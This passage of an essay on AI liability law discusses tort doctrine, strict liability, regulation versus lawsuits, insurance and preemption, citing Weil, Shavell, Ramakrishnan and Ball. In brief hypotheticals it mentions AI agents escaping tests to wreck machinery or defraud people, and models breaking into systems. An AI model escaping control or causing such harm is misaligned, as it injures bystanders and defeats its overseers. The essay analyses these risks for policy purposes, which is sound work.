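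Critics of this use of tort law point to many suits that courts have rejected. In 1999, a federal appeals court dismissed a claim against the makers of fertilizer that terrorists had turned into a bomb. New York's and Illinois's highest courts ruled against shooting victims who sued gun manufacturers over their marketing. In 2006, the Supreme Court of Canada held that the hosts of a New Year's party owed no duty to the victims of a guest who drove home with about three times the legal limit of alcohol in his blood, killing one person and seriously injuring three. The hosts knew that he drank heavily, but the court reasoned that an adult guest "does not park his autonomy at the door".

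In each case, the defendant's conduct was wrong only because it made someone else's wrongdoing more likely. Goldberg and Zipursky think that treating this as ordinary carelessness would turn tort law from a law of wrongful injuries into a general law against antisocial behaviour. They accept that courts sometimes make the more distant party pay, but on narrower grounds.

One ground for holding someone liable for an injury another person caused is that the two acted together, so the law treats the injury as something both of them did. If two drivers race and one hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian can recover from either driver. The developer and the person who attacked the hospital did not act together in this sense, and neither do a gun manufacturer and a shooter who uses its gun.

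The first person can also be liable if her conduct would have been dangerous even had everyone else behaved well. For example, a speeding driver who crashes and leaves her car jutting into the road can be liable when a second careless driver bounces off it and hits a pedestrian. This reasoning might cover an AI agent that attacks computers without being asked, but a model that only answers questions usually hurts no one until somebody acts on the answer.

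The family's best hope is to show that the developer had a special duty to control the attacker or to protect the patient. Someone who lends his car to a person he knows to be unfit to drive is liable for the crash, because he could have kept the keys. In most states, someone who sells a car to the same person is not liable, because the seller no longer controls it. A developer that runs a model on its own computers is more like the lender, especially if it has already caught the attacker writing malicious software and lets him continue. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run a copy, is more like the seller. Under this approach it would have a weaker duty, even though publishing is usually riskier because the developer can no longer cut anyone off.

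Theft is an easier case. Florida's highest court held in 2008 that an organisation that keeps anthrax must take care to prevent others from stealing it and using it to kill. Ramakrishnan cites the case to argue that a developer could be liable for failing to protect a dangerous model. Goldberg and Zipursky could probably accept this, since they already explain the duty not to lend a car to a bad driver as a responsibility for one's dangerous things. The duty would require only reasonable care, so a developer with good security would not be liable if an exceptionally skilful thief stole its model.

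A court might also ask how likely the crime was. In a British case that Huberman discusses, young offenders escaped from their guards' supervision and damaged a yacht. Lord Reid thought the guards' employer could be liable only if such conduct was very likely, not just foreseeable. This standard gives an unclear answer for AI, because the court has to decide whether to judge the likelihood of an attack by one particular user or by any user. If one user in a million would attack a hospital, an attack by any particular user is extremely unlikely, but if 100 million people use the model, the developer should expect about 100 of them to try.

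Goldberg and Zipursky's argument leaves open what courts should do next. They say that state courts have the power to recognise new duties to guard against other people's wrongdoing, and they take no position on whether governments should regulate the problem. The existing law is also less orderly than their classification suggests. Abraham and White (2025) found that the doctrines on successive wrongdoers, including negligent enabling, are inconsistent with one another, and that the connection between them had gone unnoticed for more than 150 years. Still, the rejected suits show that courts require more than foreseeable harm and a sympathetic victim before they make one person pay for another's crime. Strict liability for misuse would go further, because the hospital patient's family could recover even from a developer that had done everything reasonable to stop the attacker.

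### One success, one exception and one failure

Even if tort law developed without a plan, it can still be distorted, because it can have features that its participants would not give up. *Of Immanence and Lizard Lips* (2022) compares tort law to a soup that cooks in different kitchens have made with whatever was in season. The ingredients included public policy, the availability of insurance and practical worries about running the courts. This is a useful warning against thinking that one principle explains every rule. Three attempts to extend liability help to show which features participants would not give up.

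*MacPherson v. Buick* (1916) stretched tort law successfully. Donald MacPherson was hurt when the wooden spokes of a wheel on his car crumbled. He had bought the car from a dealer, and under the usual rule a manufacturer owed a duty of care only to its direct buyers. New York's courts already made an exception for things that threatened life, such as mislabeled poison. Cardozo extended the exception to anything that would be dangerous if carelessly made, provided the manufacturer knew that people other than its direct buyer would use it without testing it again. MacPherson still had to show that Buick had been careless and that its carelessness had injured him. Over the next fifty years, courts in nearly every state adopted the rule. The House of Lords reached a similar result in 1932, in a case about a snail in a bottle of ginger beer, and courts have since applied the idea to many other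 products.

*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) was a bolder change, because the court dropped the requirement that a plaintiff show which defendant injured her. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriages and that caused cancer in some of the daughters born afterwards. Around 200 companies had made it, and so many years had passed that Sindell could not tell whose pills her mother had taken. The Supreme Court of California let her sue the companies that had sold a substantial share of the drug, and made each liable for a part of her damages that matched its market share.

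In a 2001 essay on mass torts, Ripstein and Zipursky argued that corrective justice can accommodate a case like this. Suppose 1,000 daughters each lost $100,000, and one company had sold a fifth of the pills. It probably injured about 200 of them and did $20 million of harm. If it pays a fifth of each woman's damages, it pays the same $20 million, although most of the money goes to women it did not injure. The rule therefore makes up for missing evidence about injuries that companies did inflict, rather than making them pay merely for having created a risk.

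Most courts nevertheless declined to extend the idea. A few states adopted versions of it for DES, and New York even held companies liable when they could prove they had not made the pills in question. Others, including Illinois and Missouri, rejected it. Courts have usually refused to apply it to guns or asbestos because these products vary in how dangerous they are, whereas DES pills were much the same whoever made them. Wisconsin's highest court extended a similar rule to lead paint in 2005, but the legislature restricted it in 2011. Courts still looked for other solutions, and Ramakrishnan notes that plaintiffs with asbestos diseases have recovered far more money through other changes to the rules of proof.

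The opioid suits stretched the law of public nuisance, which traditionally dealt with things like blocking a road or polluting a river. State and local governments argued that companies had created a nuisance by promoting or carelessly supplying addictive painkillers. In 2019, a judge in Oklahoma ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million towards treating addiction and preventing overdoses. The state's highest court reversed the order in 2021, noting that the company did not control its drugs after selling them. The court also feared that almost any complaint about a dangerous product could become a nuisance suit. Two counties in Ohio won $650 million from three pharmacy chains, but in December 2024 the state's highest court held that legislation had abolished such claims. The Ohio decision is weaker evidence about the common law because the judges were interpreting a statute.

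Plaintiffs still use this legal theory, though courts have often rejected it. In 2025 a federal appeals court revived a suit by a West Virginia city and county, and companies in the opioid trade have agreed to settlements worth more than $50 billion. Plaintiffs can therefore get large sums from the theory, which may matter more to a company's lawyers than whether it is sound. But a settlement does not show that courts accept the theory, since a company may pay to avoid the risk of an enormous verdict.

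### A test of distortion

These cases suggest two questions about any proposed change. First, does the plaintiff still recover because of something the defendant did to her? Second, could a court apply the same reasoning to other industries and accept the results? MacPherson recovered because Buick's carelessness had hurt him, and Cardozo's reasoning applied as well to ginger beer as to cars. *Sindell* barely passes the first test, if one accepts that each company pays for roughly the harm it did, but its reasoning was hard to apply to products less uniform than DES. The Oklahoma suit does badly on both tests. The state did not have to connect Johnson & Johnson's conduct with any particular person's addiction, and the same argument could have made brewers and carmakers pay for drunk driving.

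A change distorts tort law if it fails both tests and develops it if it passes both. *Sindell* shows that a change can also be an exception, which courts can tolerate as long as it stays small. A rule's later history is evidence of whether it passes the second test, but not proof. Courts may reject a sound rule because it would be expensive, and *MacPherson* might have looked like a failure after ten years.

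Strict liability is easiest to justify when a developer runs a dangerous system itself, and courts could adopt it there without distorting tort law. Suppose an AI agent that a company is testing escapes and wrecks the machinery in a factory. The factory's owner could recover her own loss from the company whose system caused it, without proving carelessness. Courts already impose strict liability for blasting because it remains very dangerous even when people do it carefully, and the same reason would apply here. It would also apply to other businesses, but only to the few that create a comparable danger.

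The case for strict liability is weaker when a customer operates the system, because courts would have to abandon the distinction between using a dangerous thing and selling it. A legislature could reasonably abandon that distinction for systems that act without supervision, since the customer may have no more control over them than the victim does. A rule covering every AI product would fail the second test, because almost any useful product does some harm despite reasonable care. Abraham and Sharkey similarly argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that different uses of AI need different rules, and that courts can resolve many of the difficulties with little change to existing principles.

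Strict liability for a criminal's misuse fails the first test in most cases. The hospital patient died because of what the attacker did, and a developer that had tried hard to stop him has a good answer to her family's complaint. That answer is much weaker if the developer ignored warnings about him or left a dangerous model where he could steal it, but then the family can sue for negligence. Ramakrishnan's proposed duty to the swindled customer passes both tests for much the same reasons as *MacPherson*. Weil's punitive damages fail the first test even when the underlying strict liability rule passes it, because almost all the money reflects harm that other people might have suffered.

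## Whether the objection favours regulation

If judges should not reshape tort law to prevent an AI catastrophe, it may seem to follow that regulators should do the preventing. Spelled out, the reasoning has five steps:

1. Tort law exists to give people redress for wrongs done to them.
2. Preventing a catastrophe is not redress for a wrong.
3. So courts should not reshape tort law to prevent catastrophes.
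4. Somebody ought to prevent them.
5. So regulators should.

The third step relies on the normative premise that the new use would damage something worth keeping. It also rules out less than it seems to, because justice theorists do not object if an ordinary suit over a wrong happens to make other developers more careful.

If tort law is not meant for deterring AI catastrophe, and using it that way may damage it, there is good reason to look for another means of deterrence. But this supports regulation only if regulators can do the job and nothing else would do it just as well.

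No theory of tort law can show that regulators are competent. Ramakrishnan calls current regulation of frontier AI companies "anemic", despite some recent state laws. Van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was unclear whether the United States would ever have an adequate regime, since that would probably take federal legislation. A judge in a country without a capable regulator could accept the first three steps and still not know who should act. There are also alternatives to an agency that writes and enforces safety rules, including taxes, compulsory insurance and private inspectors.

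Economists have their own case for regulating some risks, which depends on facts about the risk and whoever creates it, not on what tort law is for.

### Shavell's four conditions

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) identified four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and safety rules: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a suit, and what each system costs to run. He concluded that existing practice is broadly sensible in using mainly liability to control the risks behind typical torts, and direct government restrictions for many activities that seriously endanger health or the environment.

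The first consideration seems to favour liability for AI. Suppose a developer knows of a $1 million test that would catch a dangerous fault but that no official has heard of. The developer has a reason to run the test if it expects to pay for the harm, but not if it only has to follow the official's rules. Developers know far more than outsiders. According to figures that Ramakrishnan cites, companies produced over 90% of the notable frontier models of 2025. Many of the leading independent testers used to work for those companies and may still own shares in them, so an agency would struggle to hire experts who were both informed and independent.

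The injurer's limited ability to pay, by contrast, favours regulation. Suppose a strictly liable developer worth $500 billion runs a one-in-1,000 risk of a $5 trillion disaster, and a $2 billion precaution would remove the risk. The precaution would prevent $5 billion of expected harm, but the developer's own expected loss is only $500 million, so it will not take the precaution. A regulator that knew of the precaution could require it. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, makes the general point that liability works well only if injurers' assets roughly match the harm they might do, and that regulation does not depend on this. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer facing a ruinous judgment has little left to lose, so it may rush out a riskier system in the hope of earning enough to survive.

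An injurer may also escape a suit because nobody can trace the harm to it. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose system it was. Ramakrishnan points out that this can affect how developers release their models. A developer that runs a model on its own computers keeps logs that may later prove what a criminal did with it. If it publishes the weights instead, the victim may never be able to show which model the criminal used. The fear of lawsuits can therefore push a developer to publish the weights, after which it cannot control how the model is used.

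Lawsuits cannot address some harms even when everyone knows the facts. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead of them, and OpenAI's next system injures someone. Weil accepts that no court could plausibly make Meta pay, even though it contributed to the injury.

Lawsuits usually cost less to administer than regulation, because they arise only after someone gets hurt, while a regulator has to inspect careful and careless companies alike. Checking every car journey, for example, would be extremely expensive. But only a few companies build the most capable AI systems, so the cost of inspecting them would be small compared with the harm at stake. Lawsuits are also expensive once they begin. Shavell reports estimates that for every dollar a victim receives, the parties and the courts spend a dollar or more on the process.

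For an uncompensable catastrophe, the developer's inability to pay and its chance of escaping suit strongly favour regulation, and cost counts little against it. If a chatbot tells one patient to take a harmful dose, the developer can pay and her family knows whom to sue, so liability works much better. Shavell (1984) found in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* that neither tool is always better, because regulators lack information and injurers sometimes avoid paying. He concluded that governments should generally use both.

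### The same conclusion for different reasons

An economist who follows Shavell and a justice theorist such as Weinrib could therefore support the same statute, one that sets safety rules to prevent catastrophe and lets people injured by AI systems bring ordinary lawsuits. The economist's reason would be the limits of damages, and Weinrib's would be the state's duty to protect everyone's rights.

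The economist and Weinrib would disagree if the facts changed. If the regulator turned out to be slow and too close to the industry, the economist might turn to near-miss damages. Weinrib would not, because a bad regulator does not turn a danger to strangers into an injury to the plaintiff. They would also disagree if lawsuits turned out not to affect anyone's behaviour. Shavell says that if incentives were not needed, it would be best to do without liability and compensate victims through insurance, which costs much less to run. Weinrib would still want the cyclist to have her claim against the driver.

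The objection therefore adds little to the economic case for regulation. Someone who thinks regulators are incompetent has no reason to change her mind on learning what tort law is for. But the objection can rule out near-miss damages as an alternative to regulation. If those damages are unjust, a regulator need not outperform them to be the better choice, though it must still be better than doing nothing.

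### Gap-filler or centrepiece

In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues debated Weil almost entirely in economic terms. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort law if they had to, but they want tort law to fill the gap until regulation arrives and to remain afterwards. One reason to keep it is that companies would find it harder to lobby courts in many states than a single agency. Another is that judges treat the breach of a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence, so the prospect of a lawsuit makes breaking the rule more expensive.

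Their most interesting worry is that liability may restrain the wrong companies. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models. The one with the lowest estimate of the chance of disaster will expect to pay the least in damages, so it will be the most eager to release its model, even if its estimate is low only because its managers are overconfident. A rule requiring every developer to run the same tests does not depend on what the managers believe. Weil's answer is compulsory insurance, which lets a more cautious insurer set the price of the risk.

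Weil mainly argues that developers understand frontier AI better than any agency could. A developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes will probably take clearly worthwhile precautions without a rule requiring them. Rules that go beyond these will be guesses, some too strict and some too lax. He also thinks regulators are good at making companies adopt established practices but poor at making them look for new ones, and no established practice makes the most capable systems safe. He cites nuclear power as a warning. Engineers know how to build safe reactors, yet he says that regulation, after Congress strengthened it in 1974, almost entirely stifled the industry.

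This is a good argument against detailed rules about how to build AI, but regulation can take other forms. A company must run trials and persuade the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it in the United States. The agency can judge the evidence without knowing how to invent drugs. Weil could reply that nobody can yet produce such evidence for the most capable AI systems, so the requirement would amount to a ban. But an insurer would lack the same evidence, and his own plan would bar a developer from releasing its system without either insurance or enough capital to take its place.

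He also argues that regulators have to estimate the risk of catastrophe just as juries would, and earlier. That is true, but a regulator can often use a much rougher estimate. The $2 billion precaution against a $5 trillion disaster is worth requiring if it removes a risk greater than one in 2,500. An official who cannot tell whether the risk is one in 100 or one in 1,000 would be right to require it either way. A jury with the same uncertainty would have to choose between $50 billion and $5 billion in punitive damages.

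The two sides are closer than their articles' titles suggest. Weil accepts that developers may be unable to defend themselves against hackers working for foreign governments, and that this may justify security rules. He also accepts that lawsuits do not solve the problem of developers moving to countries with weaker law. Both sides would combine liability with other policies, but Weil would turn to those policies where liability falls short, while van der Merwe and colleagues would use liability to fill gaps in regulation.

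### The incentive not to look

Ramakrishnan, one of the three authors who accepted the label "gap-filler" in that exchange, argued in the Wall Street Journal in September 2024 that tort law was the best way to regulate AI for the time being. He thought detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. By 2026 he believed they were appearing, and he now considers ex ante regulation urgent.

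One of Ramakrishnan's main reasons bears on who knows more about the risk, because liability may discourage developers from investigating it. Suppose an early test suggests that a model may help users make a dangerous pathogen. If the developer investigates, it may later be able to use its records to show a jury that it took care. But the records may also help a plaintiff prove that the model could have caused her injury and that the developer knew of the danger, which could expose it to punitive damages. A developer that cares only about money may do better by not investigating. Manufacturers of toxic chemicals have long had a similar incentive, but American agencies can order them to run tests. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse with AI because everyone else depends on the developers to discover what their systems might do.

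Strict liability would not solve this. The plaintiff would not have to prove carelessness, but she would still have to prove that the model injured her, and a developer that never looked for risks has created no evidence for her to use. Shavell prefers liability when companies are better informed than regulators, but his reasoning depends on companies continuing to inform themselves. If Ramakrishnan is right, the threat of damages makes developers act on what they know but also gives them a reason not to learn more.

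It is hard to say how strong this effect is. Anthropic looked for break-ins by its models and disclosed them, even though the victims could in principle have sued. Developers care about their reputations and may also want to prevent harm for its own sake. Still, a government that relied on these motives would get the least information from the companies it was most worried about.

Ramakrishnan suggests several ways legislatures could counteract the incentive. A developer that wrongfully injured someone might owe extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent auditors. After a catastrophe, its directors might be personally liable for failing to use a precaution that a comparable rival used. These penalties are easier to defend than Weil's because each responds to a particular failure that the developer could have avoided.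 Ramakrishnan leaves open whether the extra damages would go to the plaintiff or the government. A justice theorist would usually prefer the government, since a failure to hire auditors is seldom a separate wrong to the plaintiff.

He doubts that such measures would be enough. He wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce the risks, and he wants independent experts or officials to have the power to check that they do. Nothing in Weinrib's or Zipursky's work counts against such a duty, because the developer would owe it to the public and the state could enforce it before anyone was injured.

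### Ball's private inspectors

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball argues that neither lawsuits nor a central government agency should govern the development of frontier AI.

Ball's case against lawsuits concerns customers who misuse a model to hurt someone else. Fraud victims cannot sue the phone company whose lines the fraudster used, and Ball thinks AI will become just as basic to everything people do. He imagines a world of apes where someone discovers a spring whose water gives human intelligence. If the person who sold the water were liable for everything the drinkers later did, nobody would sell it. Ball also worries that juries without expertise would write the first safety standards, in whatever cases happened to arise, and that plaintiffs would sue the richest company instead of the most culpable one.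 If someone misused Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese startup that ran partly on an Anthropic model, Anthropic would be the easiest target. A single bad ruling could set American developers back months in their competition with China.

The comparison with phone companies is only partly convincing, because a model may write the fraudster's words, while a phone line only carries them. Ball acknowledges that many of the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in America. He also accepts that a developer should face liability if its own model escapes from a test and defrauds people, so his argument does not apply to the misaligned systems that concern Weil most.

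Under Ball's alternative, a government commission would license several private organisations to set safety standards and audit developers every year. Developers that chose to join would be immune from tort suits over their customers' misuse, unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If the commission revoked an organisation's licence for neglecting its work, every developer that organisation had certified would lose the immunity, which gives developers a reason to avoid lax organisations.

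Ball's plan, whether or not it would work, shows that someone can give up on using tort law to prevent catastrophe without favouring a traditional regulator. But a justice theorist has as much reason to be wary of Ball's plan as of Weil's, since Ball's would take away some injured people's claims to get developers to agree to inspections.

### Whether lawsuits deter anyone

Weil's plan depends on the threat of damages changing what companies do. There is less evidence on whether tort law deters than one would expect, given how much the economic theory relies on deterrence.

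In *Does Tort Law Deter Individuals?* (2012), Cardi, Penfield and Yoon surveyed more than 700 first-year law students. They asked the students how likely they would be to take various risks, such as letting house guests use a boat without giving them life jackets. Each student randomly received one of four versions of the survey, which differed only in what they said about the law. The threat of criminal punishment made students much less willing to take the risks, but the threat of a lawsuit had no statistically significant effect.

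In a review of an earlier version for Jotwell, John Goldberg argued that the experiment had not really tested tort law. The students who read about possible lawsuits also read that there were "no laws or rules against" the conduct. Goldberg thought they might have taken this to mean that they could do as they liked if they paid for any harm, which might even encourage them. Negligence law, by contrast, forbids carelessness. If he is right, people respond to liability partly because they take it to mean that they have done wrong. That would be a problem for Weil, because his careful but strictly liable developer would be in much the same position as those students, having broken no rule but still facing possible payment for harm.

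Studies of medical malpractice measure actual behaviour. In the early 2000s, several American states capped the damages that patients could recover for pain and other losses that have no market price. In *The deterrent effect of tort law* (2022), Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black compared hospitals in five of these states (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas, according to Jotwell) with hospitals in states that had not made the change. If liability deters carelessness, weakening it should make hospitals less safe. Zabinski and Black found that preventable injuries to patients became more common after the caps. The health researcher Jack Needleman told Medical Xpress (2022) that the most detailed research put the increase associated with caps at 16%.

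Other researchers have found less of an effect. In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, Frakes and Jena (2014) used hospital records from 1979 to 2005 and estimated that liability played at most a modest part in improving care. Michelle Mello and colleagues published a review of 37 studies in 2020, most of which found no link between the risk of liability and the quality of care. Eighteen of the 37 examined changes to tort law, according to the UCLA Center for Health Policy Research (2022). Nearly a dozen studies of road accidents have also produced mixed evidence.

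An AI company is more like a hospital than a law student. It has lawyers and accountants who can work out what a lawsuit would cost, and Ramakrishnan thinks the assumption of rational self-interest is safest for such businesses. But hospitals regularly face claims, so they can see how a change in the law affects their costs. No developer has paid damages for a catastrophe or a near miss of the kind Weil describes. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball writes that liability only weakly encourages companies to guard against extreme risks, because managers tend to avoid thinking about such enormous costs.

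Competition may weaken the effect further. Dillbary and Metcalf ran experiments on harms that several people cause together. They found that participants considered whether the harm would have happened without them, and that this led them to commit the torts that group liability should discourage. Developers often say that if they do not build a dangerous capability, a rival will. A manager who believes this may see little point in holding back, even if a court would make the company pay its share of the damages.

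Money may not be the main deterrent. Ramakrishnan cites a book on class actions which reports that, in several studies, reputational harm from litigation deterred companies more than damages did. A negligence trial can reveal that managers ignored their own safety staff, but under strict liability a plaintiff has less reason to look for such evidence. If reputation matters this much, a formula that prices risk without finding fault may do less for public safety than Weil hopes. A trial about whether the developer wronged someone may also improve safety more than Goldberg and Zipursky's argument requires.

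### Fines, taxes and required insurance

Governments can also put a price on risk without a wronged plaintiff. The simplest way is to fine developers for near misses. Suppose a published rule forbids testing a model's hacking ability on a network with an open connection to the internet, and an agency finds that a developer broke it. The agency could set the fine according to the danger, even if nobody was hurt. The treasury would keep the money, so no plaintiff would receive a windfall, and the developer would have known the rule beforehand.

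The objection to near-miss damages does not apply to such a fine, but Weinrib's conditions for public punishment do, so the state could not properly fine a developer that had followed every rule. As with damages, a developer cannot pay a fine larger than its assets, and it has a reason to hide near misses. An agency can do more about concealment than a court can, because it can inspect records before anyone complains and punish companies for failing to report. It can also be lenient with companies that come forward. American aviation regulators, for example, often waive penalties for pilots who promptly report their own inadvertent violations.

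A tax on risk deals better with bankruptcy because the developer pays before anything goes wrong. In Weil's example of a single plaintiff, the system's expected harm was $81 billion, and near-miss damages could bankrupt the developer whether or not it had cut the risk by a third. A tax would charge the developer $81 billion on release, or $27 billion less if it had cut the risk by a third.

Weil rejects a tax because the risk is hard to measure, but his formula requires the same estimate. If $81 billion is too uncertain to tax, it is not obvious why a jury may award it. He could answer that a tax requires an estimate for every release, while a court needs one only when something has gone wrong, which would save much work if near misses were rare. But an agency could apply one method to every developer and revise it as evidence accumulated, whereas separate juries might value the same risk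 very differently.

Required insurance is different because it depends on tort law. Developers will not buy enough insurance voluntarily, since a company worth $500 billion that insures itself against a $1 trillion judgment is partly paying to cover losses that bankruptcy would spare it. Shavell explains that insurance preserves the incentive to take care if the insurer can see what precautions the company takes and adjust the premium accordingly, but weakens it otherwise. Van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that insurers could price an unprecedented catastrophe, and note that insurers usually cap what they will pay.

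Justice theorists should welcome compulsory insurance for compensatory damages, because a right to compensation is worth little against a bankrupt company. They would object only if the policy also had to cover punitive damages for risks to other people. It is harder to decide who should pay above the insurer's limit. Under the Price-Anderson Act, nuclear operators buy insurance up to a ceiling and the public bears the risk beyond it. Ball thinks a collective scheme on the nuclear model might eventually suit catastrophic AI risks. Weil replies to such proposals that a ceiling makes sense for compensating victims but relieves developers of the risk they most need to worry about. A risk tax on the harm above the ceiling would meet his complaint without involving a plaintiff.

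A public charge of this kind, like fuel duty, does not imply that the payer has done wrong, and it does not require a judge to treat one person's injury as a danger to everyone. A careful developer might still object that an $81 billion tax is unfair, or that the agency's estimate is little better than a guess.

Weil would lose one advantage if he replaced punitive damages with a tax. Injured people often know about a failure before any official does, and the prospect of a large award gives them a reason to report it. A legislature could pay for that information directly. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays some informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects with their help. Under a similar scheme, a participant in Weil's clinical trial could recover her $100,000 in tort and claim a separate reward for exposing the system's deception. An engineer who noticed the deception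 before anyone fell ill could also claim a reward.

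## What victims lose if regulation replaces lawsuits

A fine, a tax on risk or a reward for informants would leave the participant in Weil's clinical trial free to sue for the $100,000 she lost. Ball's licensing plan, by contrast, offers developers immunity from some tort suits in exchange for their cooperation. Civil recourse theorists have reason to object to that exchange, though others who think tort law should not be used to prevent catastrophes might accept it. Civil recourse theorists say that the state owes injured people a power to act against whoever wronged them, and that making everyone else safer does not fulfill that duty. Their theory counts against near-miss damages, but it also limits how far regulation may displace lawsuits.

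### A right to a law of redress

Goldberg argued in *The Constitutional Status of Tort Law* (2005) that Americans have a constitutional right to some body of law that lets them seek redress for private wrongs. He bases it on the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to take anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law. Under this right, legislatures may rewrite any particular tort rule, even in ways that hurt plaintiffs, but they may not leave people without a meaningful way to respond to those who wrong them.

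Goldberg and Zipursky hold that a state which forbids victims to seek redress on their own owes them another way to get it, an idea Goldberg traces to John Locke. Regulation does not provide one, since people usually have no right to make officials enforce a rule that exists for their benefit. In 2005 the US Supreme Court rejected a claim by a mother whose husband had taken their three children in breach of a protective order and killed them. The Court held that she had no constitutional right to have the police enforce the order. Goldberg thinks such decisions make the right to sue more important. Someone who lives near a badly run laboratory may be unable to make an inspector visit it, but if it injures her she can sue it without an official's permission.

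American courts have mostly not accepted this view. When a legislature restricts tort claims, federal judges generally ask only whether it had a rational reason. They upheld a Virginia law under which a patient would recover less than $2 million even if her doctor's carelessness left her with $10 million in lifetime medical costs. Plaintiffs have done better under state constitutions. Goldberg cites a count of decisions between 1983 and 2001 in which courts struck down restrictions on tort claims 82 times and upheld them 140 times.

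He would have judges look more closely at what the claim protects, how badly the new law interferes with it and why the legislature acted. Bodily injury matters more than lost profits, and malice more than carelessness. Workers' compensation would easily pass this review. It took away employees' negligence claims but gave them benefits without proof of fault, kept employers responsible for accidents and still let workers sue over deliberate injuries. The Virginia cap could fail, because it makes the most severely injured patients pay for everyone else's access to medical care.

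If a state barred all suits against AI developers to attract technology companies, Adam Raine's parents would lose their claim over his death, even if they could prove that OpenAI had been reckless. The state's reason would be general prosperity, the kind of reason Goldberg is most suspicious of. He would defer more to a state that set safety standards for chatbots, enforced them properly and then limited suits against the companies they covered, because that law would protect the same people from the same injuries. He even accepts that a legislature might replace tort law entirely with regulation and insurance, if it set up meaningful alternative remedies. He thinks the resulting society would be very different, but not necessarily less just.

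The argument supports protecting tort law only as a law of redress. Goldberg says it does not support rules by which the government punishes or deters on the public's behalf, so it would not protect the trial participant's extra $20 million. He finds it ironic that the people most eager to protect tort law from legislatures often describe it as a form of regulation. If tort law is a form of regulation, a legislature has little reason to hesitate before replacing it with another form it prefers.

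### Adding rules and removing claims

Safety rules do not normally displace tort claims. A jury may find a company careless even if it obeyed every regulation, because the regulators may have overlooked a danger. A legislature can change this by making compliance a defence, and Congress can go further by displacing state claims with federal law, which is called preemption. *AI Malpractice* (Choi 2024) quotes the law professor Margot Kaminski's complaint that frameworks for regulating AI risk do not consider whether tort law is an adequate backstop for individual injuries.

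Congress does not always make clear which claims it means to displace. A federal cigarette law limited the "requirements" that states could impose, and in 1992 the Supreme Court read that word as covering tort claims, reasoning that tort law is a form of state regulation. In 2009 the Court let a patient sue the maker of a brand-name drug over its warnings, but in 2011 it held that federal law blocked such claims against makers of generic drugs. Two people with the same injury from the same ingredient may therefore have different rights, depending on whether the pharmacist dispensed the brand-name or the generic version.

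Zipursky argues that courts would handle preemption better if they asked who was wronged by the conduct the plaintiff is suing over. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), patients said that bone screws had injured them and that a company called Buckman had helped the manufacturer lie to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The Supreme Court unanimously held that federal law preempted their claim against Buckman, because policing fraud on a federal agency is the federal government's job. Zipursky agrees with the result, reasoning that the lie wronged the FDA and that patients who sue over it are acting as private attorneys general.

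In *Warner-Lambert v. Kent* (2008), Michigan residents claimed that Rezulin, a diabetes drug, had caused serious injuries and deaths. A Michigan statute protected makers of FDA-approved drugs from such suits unless the company had deliberately withheld or misrepresented information that would have changed the agency's decision. The plaintiffs said Warner-Lambert had done this. The company replied that they would have to prove fraud on the FDA, which *Buckman* did not allow. If the company was right, it would keep its protection even if it had deceived the FDA to get it.

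A federal appeals court rejected this reply in an opinion by Guido Calabresi. The Supreme Court then split four to four, which left his decision standing but set no national precedent. Zipursky thinks the case should have been easy. The Rezulin patients were suing because a company had carelessly sold them a dangerous drug, a wrong to them that tort law has long recognised. They needed to prove the lie only to defeat a defence. That defence assumes that the agency's experts judge safety better than jurors do, and there is no reason to trust the experts' judgment if the company hid the evidence from them.

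The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose a developer told a regulator that its model had passed a safety test when it had failed, and the model later injured someone. She could sue the developer for carelessly releasing a dangerous model. The lie alone would not give her a claim, but it should prevent the developer from using the regulator's approval as a defence. That exception would matter more for AI than for drugs if AI regulators depended even more heavily on what companies told them. It would also be odd to give a compliance defence to a developer whose regulator, unlike the FDA, which approved Rezulin, had never judged the product.

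### SB 53 and savings clauses

California's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) regulates AI developers without removing victims' existing legal claims. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and it requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state. A large developer that breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A person injured by an AI system gains no new claim, but she keeps her existing ones because the Act includes a savings clause, which says that its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 also left enforcement to the attorney general and preserved existing remedies.

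SB 53 does give one group a right to sue. It bars developers from punishing employees who work on safety incidents for reporting serious dangers, and an employee punished anyway can sue. This fits civil recourse theory well because the developer has wronged the employee personally, whereas a missing safety plan usually wrongs no one in particular.

The Act may also help injured people indirectly. In IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*, the lawyer Lily Li expects consumers to use companies' published statements as evidence in suits over unfair or deceptive practices. But developers' incident reports to the state are exempt from California's public records law. The state's annual summaries, which begin in 2027, must combine the reports and remove identifying details. Parents whose daughter died in a reported incident might learn from the summary only that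 an incident had occurred. If they sued, the court could order the developer to hand over its records.

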